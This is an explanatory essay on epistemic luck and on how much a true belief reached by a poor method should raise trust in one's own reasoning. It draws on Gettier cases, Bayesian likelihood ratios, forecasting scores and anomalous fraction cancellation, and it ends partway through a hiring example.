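# Right for the Wrong Reasons: How Lucky True Beliefs Distort Trust in One's Own Reasoning

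## What is wrong with a true belief reached by a bad route?

People sometimes believe something true without good reason. They guess, believe what they would like to be true, or follow a flawed argument, and happen to be right. Philosophers use the term "epistemic luck" for the various ways a person's belief can be true by accident. In Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes a jury that reaches a true verdict because a skilled speaker persuaded it or because it relied on hearsay, and he denies that the jurors know their verdict is true. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and good reasons for belief, still disagree about what the jurors lack.

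Lucky true beliefs also create a practical problem, because someone who was right for a bad reason often finds out only that they were right. They may then credit their reasoning for the success and trust it more than it deserves on questions where they will not be so lucky. Psychologists have studied how people respond to such successes, but the first question is the philosophical one of what, if anything, is wrong with the belief itself.

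In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, forecasters predict heavy rain all day, but an optimist believes that it will not rain because, say, she has planned a picnic. The day stays dry, so her belief is true. Its *basis*, meaning the reasons or causes it actually rests on, is a wish. She may also be able to cite facts about the sky that favour a dry day, but these are part of the basis only if they help to produce or sustain her belief.

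A *method* is a repeatable way of arriving at beliefs, such as a rule of thumb, a type of argument or a trusted source. The optimist's method is to believe what she hopes. Its *reliability* is the share of the resulting beliefs that are true, and this depends heavily on the range of questions she uses it on. In a desert town, the belief that it will stay dry is true almost every day, whatever the reason for holding it. But if it rains on nine in ten of the days when forecasters predict heavy rain, an optimist who hopes for sun on all of those days is right one time in ten.

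A belief is *justified* when the person holds it on a basis that properly supports it, whether or not it is true. The optimist's neighbour read the forecast, believed it and stayed at home. His belief was justified even though it was false, and he reasoned better than the optimist, whose true belief was unjustified. Philosophers disagree about what counts as proper support. Internalists hold that it depends only on what is in the believer's mind, such as experiences and memories. Process reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can tell. The optimist's belief is unjustified by either standard, so the dispute can mostly be set aside.

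### Bad routes to the truth

The simplest bad route is the lucky guess. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dealer asks a card player called Dylan to name the top card of a freshly shuffled deck. Dylan is fond of jacks, comes to believe that the card is the jack of hearts, and is right, though the chance of that was only 1 in 32. Wishful thinking is a little different, because a wish always pushes the belief in the same direction. The push has no connection with the facts, so the belief is right only when the facts happen to match the wish.

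Other routes look more like reasoning. A man reads a forecast of dry weather in last week's newspaper, which he mistakes for today's, and concludes that he can leave his umbrella at home. His inference is fine, but it rests on a false premise. A woman sees that the street is wet and reasons that, since overnight rain would have made it wet, it must have rained. Her premises are true, but her argument is invalid because a street-cleaning lorry would also have left the street wet. If it did rain, her belief is true, but she would have believed the same thing if the lorry had been the cause. A person can even get a true belief from a liar who is mistaken about the facts and so tells the truth by accident.

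The oddest route is to have good evidence but form the belief for some other reason. A juror hears a sound prosecution case, then votes to convict because the defendant has a suspicious face. She had all the evidence she needed for a justified belief in the defendant's guilt, but she based her belief on none of it.

The man with the old newspaper is a borderline case. If he was careless, his belief was unjustified. But if his newsagent had put last week's copies on today's pile, he had every reason to think he was reading today's forecast, and his belief was justified. A justified belief can still be true only by luck, and the most famous example in modern epistemology depends on this possibility.

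### Gettier's case, and which kinds of luck do harm

Until 1963, most epistemologists held that knowledge is justified true belief. Edmund Gettier then published two counterexamples, one of which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells with slight changes. Smith is waiting for a job interview. She watches another candidate, Nelson, count ten coins and put them back in her pocket, and she overhears the boss say that Nelson will get the job. Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in her pocket. But the boss misspoke. Smith will get the job, and by chance she also has ten coins in her pocket. Her belief is true and she inferred it validly from good evidence, but hardly anyone thinks she knew it.

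Smith, the optimist, Dylan and the juror are all lucky, but only Smith is justified, and this affects what each may conclude about themselves. Suppose Smith learns that her belief was true but never hears about the boss's slip. If she decides that watching people count coins and listening to bosses are good ways of finding out about coins and jobs, she is right, even though this success did nothing to show it. But an optimist who decides that her hopes are a good guide to the weather is wrong.

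Most of the luck involved in believing things is harmless. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Is Lucky Belief Justified?*, sorts it by where it enters. A person may be lucky to exist or to have working eyes (capacity luck), to have formed any belief on the matter (doxastic luck), or to have come across the evidence (evidential luck). The fact in question may also have come about by luck (content luck). A bank teller who happens to look up just as a robber's mask slips, and recognises the bank's president, is lucky to have her evidence, but she still knows who robbed the bank. The harmful kind is what philosophers call veritic luck, where it is an accident that the belief is true given how the person came to hold it. Smith and the optimist both have this kind of luck.

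The philosopher Duncan Pritchard proposes to make "accident" precise with the concept of veritic luck. A belief is true by veritic luck if it is true but would have been false in nearly all the situations that could easily have arisen instead, had the person formed it in the same way. The optimist's belief fits this definition, since on most days with such a forecast her hope would have led her to a false belief. Broncano-Berrocal describes a case that does not fit. Adam sees a branch shaped like a snake and believes that there is a snake in the tree. A real snake is on the far side of the trunk, where it has always lived and always will. Adam could not easily have been wrong, yet it is plainly a coincidence that he is right. The case suggests that the problem is a missing connection between what produced the belief and what makes it true, and that this connection can be missing even when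 the person could not easily have been wrong.

Luck of some kind is unavoidable. Even a person with an excellent method is lucky to live in a world where it works, and a twin whose experiences a demon had faked from birth would feel just as sure of it. So the complaint against the optimist cannot simply be that luck played a part. The distinction between her and Smith is also open to dispute. Most epistemologists think that veritic luck deprives a person of knowledge but not justification, whereas Broncano-Berrocal argues that luck in how people form beliefs can deprive them of justification too. If he is right, some people in Smith's position lack justification, contrary to the textbook account, but the optimist lacks it either way.

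### The self-trust error

*Self-trust* is the confidence that a person places in their own ways of forming beliefs. The *self-trust error* is to raise it because a belief proved true, when the truth of that belief is little or no evidence about the method. The optimist makes this error if she goes home from her dry picnic and reasons as follows:

1. I was right, so my method is reliable.
2. My method is reliable, so my other beliefs deserve more confidence.

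Inferring that a method is reliable from one success means judging how often it works from a single result. Poor methods also produce true beliefs, some of them quite often, so how strongly one success supports a method's reliability depends on how likely a poor method was to produce the same result. The optimist also has to identify her method correctly before she can credit it with the success. She is unlikely to describe it as believing what she hopes. If she calls it a feel for the weather, she is crediting a method she did not use and may not have.

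If the optimist's method were reliable, she could reasonably trust the other beliefs it yields on similar questions. But "my other beliefs" tends to include more than those. A chess player who has proved over thousands of games that her judgment of positions is excellent still has no reason on that account to trust her opinions about interest rates. If she does trust them, she is right that her method is reliable but wrong to extend that confidence to beliefs the method did not produce. If a dry afternoon makes the optimist surer of her hunch about a used car, she makes the same mistake and is also wrong to think her method reliable.

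Trusting oneself more after a success is often just learning. People find out which of their methods work partly by seeing how things turn out, and ignoring results entirely would be a mistake. But raising one's self-trust is an error when the result would have looked much the same even if the method were worthless.

### If the belief is true anyway, what is missing?

Perhaps nothing is wrong with the optimist's belief about the rain itself. It was true, the picnic went well, and the trouble may begin only with what she concludes from it. Philosophers have taken this thought seriously since Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates remarks that a true belief about the road to Larissa will get a traveller there just as well as knowledge would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out Plato's answer that knowledge is tied down in a way that mere true belief is not. A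 traveller who merely happens to be right may turn back if the road seems at first to lead the wrong way, while one who knows the road will keep going. This answer has some merit, although a strong enough wish can also keep someone from giving up a belief.

In the modern form of the puzzle, Zagzebski points out in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (2003) that we value reliable espresso machines because we value good espresso, but a good cup is no better for having come from a reliable machine. If true beliefs are like cups of espresso, then a true belief from a reliable method is worth no more than the same belief from an unreliable one. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. It is mainly a problem for those who define knowledge as reliably produced true belief and also think that true belief is all that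 matters in inquiry, since they seem forced to conclude that knowledge is no better than a true belief reached by luck.

Zagzebski still thinks the route matters. She rejects the picture of beliefs as products and thinks a person is related to what they know as an agent is related to an act. An act can be better or worse because of the motive behind it, and the agent gets credit for what is good in it. Likewise, a person who reaches the truth out of a love of truth, and by using their own mind well, gets credit for reaching it. The optimist gets no credit for being right about the weather, because what she cared about was her picnic.

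Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, reply with the same espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good espresso and stays in the kitchen, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too. That is less likely if today's cup was a fluke from a bad machine. They then imagine a driver who uses a navigation system to reach Larissa by a road with two forks. The system gives the driver a true belief about the first fork, either because it is reliable or by chance. Suppose the reliable system is right at 95% of forks and the unreliable one at half of them. The driver then has a 95% chance of correct advice at the second fork with the reliable system, but only a 50% chance with the other.

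Their claim can be written as an inequality between two conditional probabilities:

P(F | S knows that p) > P(F | S merely truly believes that p)

Here F stands for further true beliefs of a similar kind and S for the believer. The point is compatible with Zagzebski's remark about the cup. Being reliably produced does not improve today's belief, but the person who has it is better placed than someone with the same belief and a bad method. Olsson (2009), in *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem*, compares this value to that of a good medical test result, which is good because of what it indicates, even though it does not make the patient healthy.

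All this depends on the person using the method again. Goldman and Olsson name four conditions: the same type of problem has to recur, the method has to remain available, the person has to tend to reuse a method that gave no trouble, and a method that is reliable in one situation has to be reliable in similar ones. They think these conditions normally hold and admit that the extra value disappears when they fail. Someone loses nothing in this sense by choosing a bad method if they will never face the question or use the method again.

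Olsson reports a further objection from the philosopher Joachim Horvath. Most people have several methods for answering most questions, some good and some bad. A woman who could have looked for herself might instead believe an unreliable acquaintance who happens to be right. Her eyes are as good as ever, so why should her prospects of forming true beliefs be any worse? Olsson answers that her choice of method matters because, when the question comes up again, the acquaintance will probably still be around and she will probably ask him again. That seems right as far as habits go, but it also shows how much the argument depends on them. If she asked him once because she was in a hurry, and looks for herself next time, Horvath's objection stands.

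The same habit of reusing methods that gave no trouble also leads people to keep a bad method when it happens to produce a true belief, which matters more for self-trust than for the value of knowledge. In this one respect, a lucky true belief is worse than an honest mistake, because a mistake can expose the bad method. Olsson observes that a false belief is more likely to lead to a surprise, such as a dead-end street, and so to make the person less likely to use the method again. He says this in defense of reliable methods, but it holds for unreliable ones too. A driver whose faulty navigation system sends her into a dead end at the first fork has a reason to switch it off, but if it happens to be right, she leaves it on.

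Another of Olsson's examples illustrates the loss. A traveller who must pass three junctions asks a local man for directions. The man gives the right answer for the first junction and offers to come along. A friend then tells the traveller privately that the man is right this time, but only by luck. Any sensible traveller would now hesitate to take the man along, though the warning would be irrelevant if all that mattered was having a true belief about the first junction. A person who was right by luck is in the same position, except that they are their own guide and usually have no one to warn them.

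Many people feel that a true belief reached by a bad route lacks something, even when the question will never come up again. Goldman and Olsson offer a separate explanation for this feeling. Because reliable methods usually lead to truth, people come to value the methods for their own sake, and then value each use of them, much as they admire a good motive even when the resulting action does no good. This psychological explanation accounts for the feeling but doesn't show that it is correct. Goldman and Olsson also concede that value does not always spread in this way. For example, relief from a headache is no better because it came from an aspirin.

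### Ignoring the good evidence one has

Reuse does not easily explain what is wrong with a juror convicting because of a face. Her belief that the defendant is guilty is as likely to be true as that of a juror who followed the evidence, given that both sat through the same trial. In *Propositional epistemic luck, epistemic risk, and epistemic justification*, Bondy and Pritchard (2016) try to explain what is wrong with her belief when she forms it.

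Their main example is Helen, whose roommate Joe truthfully told her that he put ice cream in the freezer. Helen accepts that roommates are generally good sources on household matters, but she makes an exception for ice cream. She believes there is ice cream because she dreads an empty freezer, and every morning she recites a litany about it until she feels sure. Philosophers say that Helen has *propositional* justification, because she has good reasons to think there is ice cream, but lacks *doxastic* justification, because her belief isn't based on those reasons.

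Bondy and Pritchard think the problem is that Helen is merely lucky to have good reasons for something she would have believed anyway. They call this propositional epistemic luck. Joe could easily have forgotten to tell her, or bought no ice cream, and she would still have recited the same litany and believed the same thing with nothing to support it. The same luck appears in the example of the jurors, which they borrow from the philosopher John Turri. Miss Knowit and Miss Not both hear good evidence that Mr Mansour is guilty, and he is. Miss Knowit convicts him because of the evidence, but Miss Not convicts him because he looks suspicious, and would have done so even if the prosecution had presented a weaker case.

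Bondy and Pritchard discuss some exceptions. Suppose that Joe has a compulsion to buy ice cream every day and proudly announces each purchase. Helen is then in no danger of lacking good evidence. They answer by comparing her to a rally driver who is protected by a guardian angel without knowing it. He is perfectly safe, but given what he knows, he is right to regard his driving as dangerous. Likewise, Helen should regard her belief as risky because she has no reason to think that her evidence is secure. The remaining exception is a believer who knows that good evidence will always be there but deliberately believes for a bad reason. Bondy and Pritchard doubt that such a person is possible. If one is, they grant that the person runs no risk, but say that the belief falls short of knowledge because its truth is in no way due to the person's use of their own mind. This is close to what Zagzebski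 says about credit, and it suggests that risk is only part of what is wrong with a badly based belief.

Miss Not could easily make the self-trust error. If a confession later proves the verdict correct, she may decide that she can tell a guilty man by his face. The prosecution's evidence made her verdict safe this time, but there will be no such evidence when a shifty-looking defendant is innocent. It is a separate question whether she should still believe that Mansour is guilty once she notices how she came to believe it, because the evidence she ignored still exists.

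### Striking out the sixes

In arithmetic, we can count exactly how bad a method is. Doron Zeilberger's foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017) retells a story from the game theorist Haim Shapira. (Ekhad is Zeilberger's computer, which he credits as an author.) Shapira was teaching probability to engineering students and got the answer 16/64. He crossed out the 6s in the numerator and denominator, which left the correct value, 1/4. In this account, nobody spoke for a whole minute, until one student objected.

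The student was right to object. A fraction keeps its value when one divides the top and the bottom by the same number, and striking out a digit is not division. According to MathWorld's *Anomalous Cancellation*, the trick works for exactly four proper fractions with two digits above and below the line:

- 16/64 = 1/4
- 19/95 = 1/5
- 26/65 = 2/5
- 49/98 = 4/8

Try it on 12/24. Striking out the 2s gives 1/4, and the right answer is 1/2.

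Algebra shows why the successes are so few. If the digits are a, b and c, the fraction is (10a + b)/(10b + c), and striking out the shared digit b leaves a/c. The two are equal only when c(9a + b) = 10ab. For 16/64, both sides are 60. For 12/24, the left side is 44 and the right side is 20. Excluding zeros, there are 360 proper fractions of this form, and the equation holds for four of them, so the method is right a little over 1% of the time. On a worksheet containing only those four fractions, it would be right 100% of the time, and a pupil who used it would get full marks.

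It is less obvious how a pupil who gets 16/64 right has been lucky, since the fraction could not have equalled anything other than 1/4 and the pupil's belief could not have been false. As with Adam and the snake, the luck lies in the lack of any connection between striking out the sixes and the equality of the two fractions. The same method can fail on other fractions. A pupil who has learned from 16/64 that matching digits can be struck out will write down 1/4 for 12/24, which is 1/2, and see no reason to check it. *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation* (2023) relates the four successes to the number of digits and to the base in which the numbers are written, which is the 10 in the equation above. So there is a good explanation of why the trick works on 16/64, but the pupil did not use it to reach the answer.

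## How much should being right raise your trust in how you reason?

A teacher can get a pupil to stop simplifying fractions by striking out matching digits by listing the 356 fractions on which the trick fails. Most methods have no such list, because nobody can write down every question a person will ever answer by hunch or by believing a favourite newspaper. People therefore have to estimate how reliable their methods are from the few answers they have been able to check. A true belief is evidence that a method is good only to the extent that a good method was more likely than a poor one to produce it.

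Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, turns this comparison into arithmetic. It is simplest with odds, where a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. In the form given in Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds. For a method and a single success, that is:

P(good | right) / P(poor | right) = [P(good) / P(poor)] × [P(right | good) / P(right | poor)]

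P stands for probability and the upright bar for "given that", so P(right | good) is the probability that the belief is true given that the method is good. The prior odds, P(good) / P(poor), are the odds that the method is good before anyone checks the belief. The *likelihood ratio*, P(right | good) / P(right | poor), is how many times as probable a true belief is with a good method as with a poor one. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the odds that the method is good now that the belief has proved true.

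Suppose a good method is right 80% of the time, a poor one is right 50% of the time, and a person has no idea which she has. Her prior odds are 1 to 1. One success has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so it raises the odds that her method is good to 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62%. If she is right ten times in a row, and the successes are independent, the odds rise to 1.6^10, or about 110 to 1, a probability of 99%.

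So one success should raise her trust a little, and ten should raise it a lot. Each failure multiplies the odds that her method is good by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, so a single failure would take her from 50% to 29%. Eight successes and two failures, the average result of a good method over ten tries, would leave her at 87%.

Initial confidence in the method also matters. If the method is to believe what one hopes, a starting chance of 50% that it is good is far too high. Someone who starts at 1% should be only 53% confident that the method is good after ten straight successes.

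The optimist with the picnic looked only at the top of the likelihood ratio, a mistake that the vocabulary makes easy. Statisticians call P(right | good) the "likelihood" that the method is good. In ordinary English, that phrase would mean P(good | right), which is what she is trying to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* describes the term "likelihood" as unfortunate but now unavoidable.

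### Easy questions

Now suppose the questions are so easy that a good method is right 97% of the time and a poor one 95%. The likelihood ratio of a success falls to 1.02. Ten successes in a row multiply the odds by only 1.23, which raises the probability that the method is good from 50% to 55%. To reach 99%, the person would need about 220 successes in a row, and even the good method has only about a 1 in 800 chance of producing that many.

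On questions like these, failures provide nearly all the information. One failure multiplies the odds by 0.03/0.05, or 0.6, which offsets the effect of about 25 successes.

The blogger Scott Alexander's essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" is about people whose jobs involve questions that nearly always have the same answer. A security guard works in a building that hardly anyone would want to rob. Whenever he hears a noise he checks, and it is always the wind. Eventually he stops checking and is still right 99.9% of the time, but Alexander points out that his employer could replace him with a rock that has "there are no robbers" written on it. A doctor who tells every patient that their symptoms are nothing serious is right about as often, but misses any patient who has cancer.

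A poor method can even do better than a good one on easy questions. In another of Alexander's stories, a queen employs experts to predict whether a volcano will erupt. The chance of an eruption is one in a thousand each year. The honest experts study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm. The others secretly consult a rock with "the volcano is not erupting" written on it. The queen punishes the false alarms and promotes the rock's followers, and centuries later nobody is left to warn of an eruption.

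Suppose that honest experts raise a false alarm in one quiet year out of 20. An honest expert then has a 60% chance of getting through ten quiet years without a mistake, while a follower of the rock is certain to. If the queen started at even odds, ten correct predictions in a row should have made her 63% confident that her adviser was using the rock, but she took them as a sign of expertise.

Real forecasters have this problem too. In 1884, Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts. Tornadoes are rare, so most of his successes were correct forecasts of no tornado. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian centre for weather and climate research, rescores his results with a measure that subtracts the successes expected by chance alone. By that measure, he improved on chance by 36%. He had real skill,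 but the number of correct forecasts was a poor guide to how much skill he had.

One remedy is to compare people only on the same questions. On forecasting websites, users can improve their scores by choosing easy questions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) corrects for this by subtracting the average score on each question from the forecaster's score, then dividing by the spread of scores on that question. Being right about something that everyone else also got right then adds almost nothing to a forecaster's score.

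The scores are usually Brier scores. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Even Brier scores can hide skill when easy and hard questions are mixed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which half of the questions are coin tosses and the other half concern events with a 5% chance of happening. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin tosses, and averages about 0.125. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the rest, and averages about 0.1. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, but anyone worried about rare events such as earthquakes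 would rather have the first.

### Shared assumptions

The jump from 62% to 99% depended on the ten successes being independent, and successes often aren't. Independence here means that, once we know whether the method is good or poor, one success doesn't make the next more likely.

Suppose someone assumes interest rates will fall and bases ten predictions on that assumption, about house prices, bank profits, the exchange rate and so on. All ten come true if the assumption is true and fail if it is false. A good method would have got the assumption right 80% of the time and a poor one 50%. The ten successes together therefore have the same likelihood ratio as one success, 0.8/0.5, and the person should be 62% confident that the method is good, rather than the 99% that ten independent successes would justify. If the predictions rested on two separate assumptions, the figure would be 72%.

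This is slightly too harsh if working out the consequences also took some skill. A person who knows that rates will fall can still be wrong about what happens to banks, so being right about that deserves some credit for understanding banks. But the prediction about interest rates still counts as only one prediction.

Paleka and colleagues, whose subject is computer programs that make forecasts, describe a case that applies equally to people. A forecaster in September 2024 has to answer many questions about American politics and economics in 2025, such as whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. A careful forecaster estimates each answer under both possible winners and averages the two according to how likely each winner is. A forecaster who simply assumes one winner will look brilliant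 on dozens of questions if that candidate wins. (People sometimes gamble like this on purpose, but it makes no difference to the arithmetic.)

Paleka and colleagues suggest testing such a forecaster over several separate periods. The forecasts have to start from different dates, not just be settled at different times, so that the outcome of the 2024 election is unknown in only one of the tests. They add that some events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, affect almost every question worth asking.

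The same problem arises when a person checks a belief by asking others. In Alexander's essay, someone who is 99.9% sure that nothing will happen consults several experts, who all agree, and becomes 99.999% sure. But the experts were using the same rule of thumb as that person, so their agreement added no evidence.

### How long skill takes to show

Even when questions are independent and reasonably difficult, it can take many of them to distinguish skill from luck. In the first example, the good method was right far more often than the poor one, but many real differences in skill are smaller. Flipping a coin gets at least six out of ten yes-or-no questions right 38% of the time, so a score of six is hardly any evidence that a person does better than chance.

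NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from an American standards agency's handbook, has a formula for how many cases it takes to tell two success rates apart. It was written for manufacturers checking their share of defective products, but it works for any proportion:

N ≥ [ (zα √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + zβ √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

N is the number of forecasts, p₀ is the success rate of someone with no skill, and p₁ is the success rate of someone with the skill. The value of zα depends on how often we let an unskilled forecaster pass by luck, and is 1.645 for 5%. The value of zβ depends on how often we want a skilled forecaster to pass, and is 0.842 for 80%. To tell a forecaster who is right 60% of the time from a coin toss, p₀ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.6. The top of the fraction is then 1.235. Dividing by 0.1 gives 12.35, and squaring gives about 153. A correction for the fact that successes come in whole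 numbers raises this to 163.

The same formula, without the correction, gives these figures for other comparisons:

| Success rate without skill | Success rate with skill | Independent forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 15 |
| 50% | 60% | 153 |
| 50% | 55% | 617 |
| 95% | 97% | 631 |

Someone who makes one independent forecast a week would need almost three years to make 153, and she would have to get about 87 right to pass the test. Even a pass can be weak evidence of skill. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time is only about 3 times as likely as a coin to get exactly 87 right. For 92, the number such a forecaster can expect to get right, the ratio is about 24 to 1.

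Probability forecasts carry more detail than right-or-wrong answers, but luck still affects scores more than skill does until there are many questions. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares an imaginary forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is always ten percentage points off. If the events are really 50-50, the error worsens the second forecaster's Brier score by an average of 0.01 per question. On any one question, luck typically moves her score by 0.1, which is ten times as much. Averaged over many questions, the effect of luck shrinks with the square root of their number, so it takes 100 questions to bring it down to the size of the error. The worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of beating the perfect one over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400.

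MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, applied this reasoning to himself. He won his department's prediction tournament for the 2010 football World Cup with back-of-the-envelope estimates. The runner-up, his head of department, had been copying the bookmakers' odds. MacKay's average score over the 64 matches was better by 0.002, and he reckons a winner needs a lead of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster. He concludes that he had probably been lucky. In later tournaments, he did much worse once other players began to use data from the football authorities.

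### Which method gets the credit?

The examples so far have assumed that the person knows which method to credit. But a single true belief can be described as the product of many methods. Suppose a woman reads a newspaper report, has a feeling that the minister in it will resign, and is right. She could credit her intuition, her reading of that newspaper, her understanding of politics, or her judgment in general. These differ in reliability, and she can't tell from the success alone which to credit.

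Philosophers call this the *generality problem*, a long-standing objection to process reliabilism, which judges a belief by the process behind it. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) illustrates it with someone who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree nearby. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so it makes no sense to ask how often they lead to truth. Only a type of process can be reliable, and this process belongs to many types. It is a case of seeing, of identifying a tree by its leaf shape, and, because window glass is solid, of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. Seeing is fairly reliable, but identifying trees behind solid obstructions generally is not.

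Reliabilists therefore need a rule for picking the type that counts. Conee and Feldman require the rule to be principled, so that nobody can pick the type case by case to get the answer they want. It must also give sensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, without relying on some other standard, such as whether the person had good evidence. They look for such a rule in common sense, in psychology and in the context of conversation, and find none that works. They call the prospects "worse than bleak". According to an overview on PhilArchive, it is still undecided whether any of the published replies succeeds.

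One of their examples shows how a narrow enough description of a method can make any lucky success look like the work of a perfect method. Two people look at the same elm leaf and correctly believe that the tree is an elm. One knows what elms look like. The other believes that the magic number for elms is nine, counts the notches along the edge of the leaf, divides by six because that is his "tree number", and gets nine. Only an elm has a leaf with exactly those notches, so his method never fails if we describe it as "going from a leaf that looks exactly like this to the belief that the tree is an elm", even though using numerology to identify trees is hopeless.

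A person who only wants to know how far to trust herself can estimate how likely she is to be right about the next question by looking at how she has done on similar ones. Unlike the reliabilist, she doesn't need a rule that picks out the one correct description for every belief.

Suppose a forecaster has made ten predictions about football, nine of them right, and ten about politics, five of them right. Overall, she was right 70% of the time. But if the next question is about politics, that figure is misleading, because her record on politics is no better than chance. Splitting her record by subject makes it more relevant but leaves only ten cases in each category. She can't avoid this trade-off, and the best she can do is choose the categories before she looks at the results.

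### Carrying credit to other subjects

Success in one subject is evidence about your reasoning in another only if you use the same method in both. If the chess player with opinions about interest rates forms them in a completely different way from her judgments of positions, her chess results are just as probable whether she reasons well or poorly about interest rates. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so her chess results don't change the odds that she reasons well about interest rates.

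Often a person isn't sure whether the method is the same. Let s be the probability that it is, and suppose that ten successes in the first subject have raised her trust in the method there from 50% to 99%. If she started at 50% in the second subject too, her trust there should now be:

s × 99% + (1 − s) × 50%

This comes to 55% if s is 10%, and to about 75% if s is 50%. The calculation assumes that a method that is good in one subject is also good in the other, so these figures are somewhat high.

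Even closely related questions can call for different methods. Conee and Feldman describe a man who is well trained to recognise elms but has only a vague idea of what deciduous trees look like, and who doesn't realise that all elms are deciduous. When he looks at an elm, he has good reason to believe that it is an elm but less reason to believe that it is deciduous, even though the second belief is less specific. Being right about a hundred elms gives him little reason to trust his opinions about which trees lose their leaves.

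Even when you use the same method, past success may not carry over to new cases. Anyone can recognise a giraffe at a glance, but people who glance at a crocodile will often mistake it for an alligator. Another of Conee and Feldman's characters works out what philosophy articles are about by reading only the last paragraph. This works well when the author states the theme there. If he starts with a journal whose authors always do, he will build up an excellent record, but the method will mislead him when he moves to a journal whose authors often don't.

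A person can also misidentify the method behind a correct belief. In another of their examples, a woman glimpses a bird in bad light and names the species. An onlooker thinks she is judging from the glimpse and dismisses her belief, but she recognised the song. If she made the same mistake about herself, she would credit her eyesight and trust it the next time a silent bird flew past at dusk.

### Learning about the world and learning about one's reasoning

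An outcome can also teach people something about the world without showing whether they reasoned well. In *Rationality in Hindsight*, Bronfman separates these two lessons using an imaginary basketball star, LeBron Jones, who must choose between staying in Cleveland and moving to Miami. A fan has read everything about the decision. Cleveland offers more money, a longer contract and devoted home supporters, while Miami has a bigger media market and a better chance of winning championships. The fan thinks the evidence slightly favours Cleveland, but LeBron goes to Miami.

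The fan has learned that loyalty apparently matters less to star players than the fan had thought, and this will affect future predictions. It doesn't follow that the fan reasoned badly. Perhaps the evidence really did favour Cleveland and LeBron did something that nobody could reasonably have expected. In that case, the fan should change their beliefs about basketball players. But if the evidence had pointed to Miami all along and the fan misjudged it, the fan has reason to trust their own judgment less.

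Bronfman argues that LeBron's move to Miami is at least some evidence that it was not rational to expect him to stay in Cleveland. If the evidence favoured Cleveland, we should be more confident that he would stay than if it did not, just as we would give weight to the opinion of an expert who had read the same evidence and reasoned better. In general, an outcome is evidence for any hypothesis that makes it more probable, and Bronfman sees no reason to make an exception for hypotheses about what it was rational to believe.

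Bronfman argues that the fan's mistake is some evidence against the fan's reasoning, even though good evidence is sometimes misleading and bad luck may be the right explanation. Bronfman compares the mistake to ten heads in a row from a coin that is either fair or two-headed. The coin may still be fair, but the ten heads are evidence that it isn't.

Bronfman allows for some exceptions. In one, passengers on a sinking ship must decide whether to board a life raft, which is less likely to reach the shore if it is nearly full. If the evidence supports confidence in the raft, more people will board it, which makes it less safe. So learning that the raft reached the shore might not be evidence that confidence in it was rational.

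Bronfman doesn't try to measure how strong this evidence is, but the likelihood ratio gives an idea. Suppose the fan was 70% confident that the evidence favoured Cleveland, and that LeBron had a 60% chance of staying if it did and a 40% chance if it favoured Miami. After the move, the fan's confidence in having read the evidence correctly should fall to 61%. If LeBron had stayed, it should have risen to 78%. Being right about a close call should therefore raise the fan's self-trust only slightly.

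The effect is much larger when the possible readings of the evidence give very different probabilities. Hedden's *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* gives the example of a person who analyses data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version of the formula gives someone exposed to the chemical a 99.9% chance of getting the cancer, and the other gives a 0.1% chance. The person has no idea which version is right. If they then learn that someone who was exposed did get the cancer, they should become 99.9% confident in the first version.

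People show hindsight bias when learning that a conclusion is true makes them think the evidence supported it more strongly. Hedden argues that some hindsight bias is rational, though psychologists generally treat it as an error. If learning that the evidence supports a conclusion should make people more confident in the conclusion, then learning that the conclusion is true should make them more confident that the evidence supported it. This follows from probability theory, in which P(A | B) is greater than P(A) exactly when P(B | A) is greater than P(B). Hedden accepts that people can still raise their confidence too much, or raise it to protect their self-esteem.

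A long record is better evidence of good reasoning than a single outcome, but it isn't conclusive. Bronfman describes a superstitious theory about winning lottery numbers. If someone has secretly rigged the lottery to match the theory, its followers will keep winning, and their record will correctly show that the method works. But they had no good reason to trust it when they bought their first tickets.

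## What besides good reasoning produces a good record?

Ordinary circumstances can give someone a good record that owes little to good reasoning. People often see the outcomes of only some of their decisions, and they sometimes bring about the outcomes they predicted. A forecaster who keeps predicting disasters will occasionally be right and may become famous for it. Even someone who picks up odd opinions at random will be right about a few and can choose to mention only those.

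### Seeing only the people you hired

Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and 60 of them would do well if hired. The employer thinks he can judge people by their handshakes, but his choices are no better than random. On average, he divides the applicants like this:

| | Would succeed | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 12 | 8 |
| Rejected | 48 | 32 |

The firm then trains its new employees, and the training prevents four of what would have been eight failures. The employer sees 16 of his 20 hires succeed, a rate of 80%, although he has no skill at choosing them.

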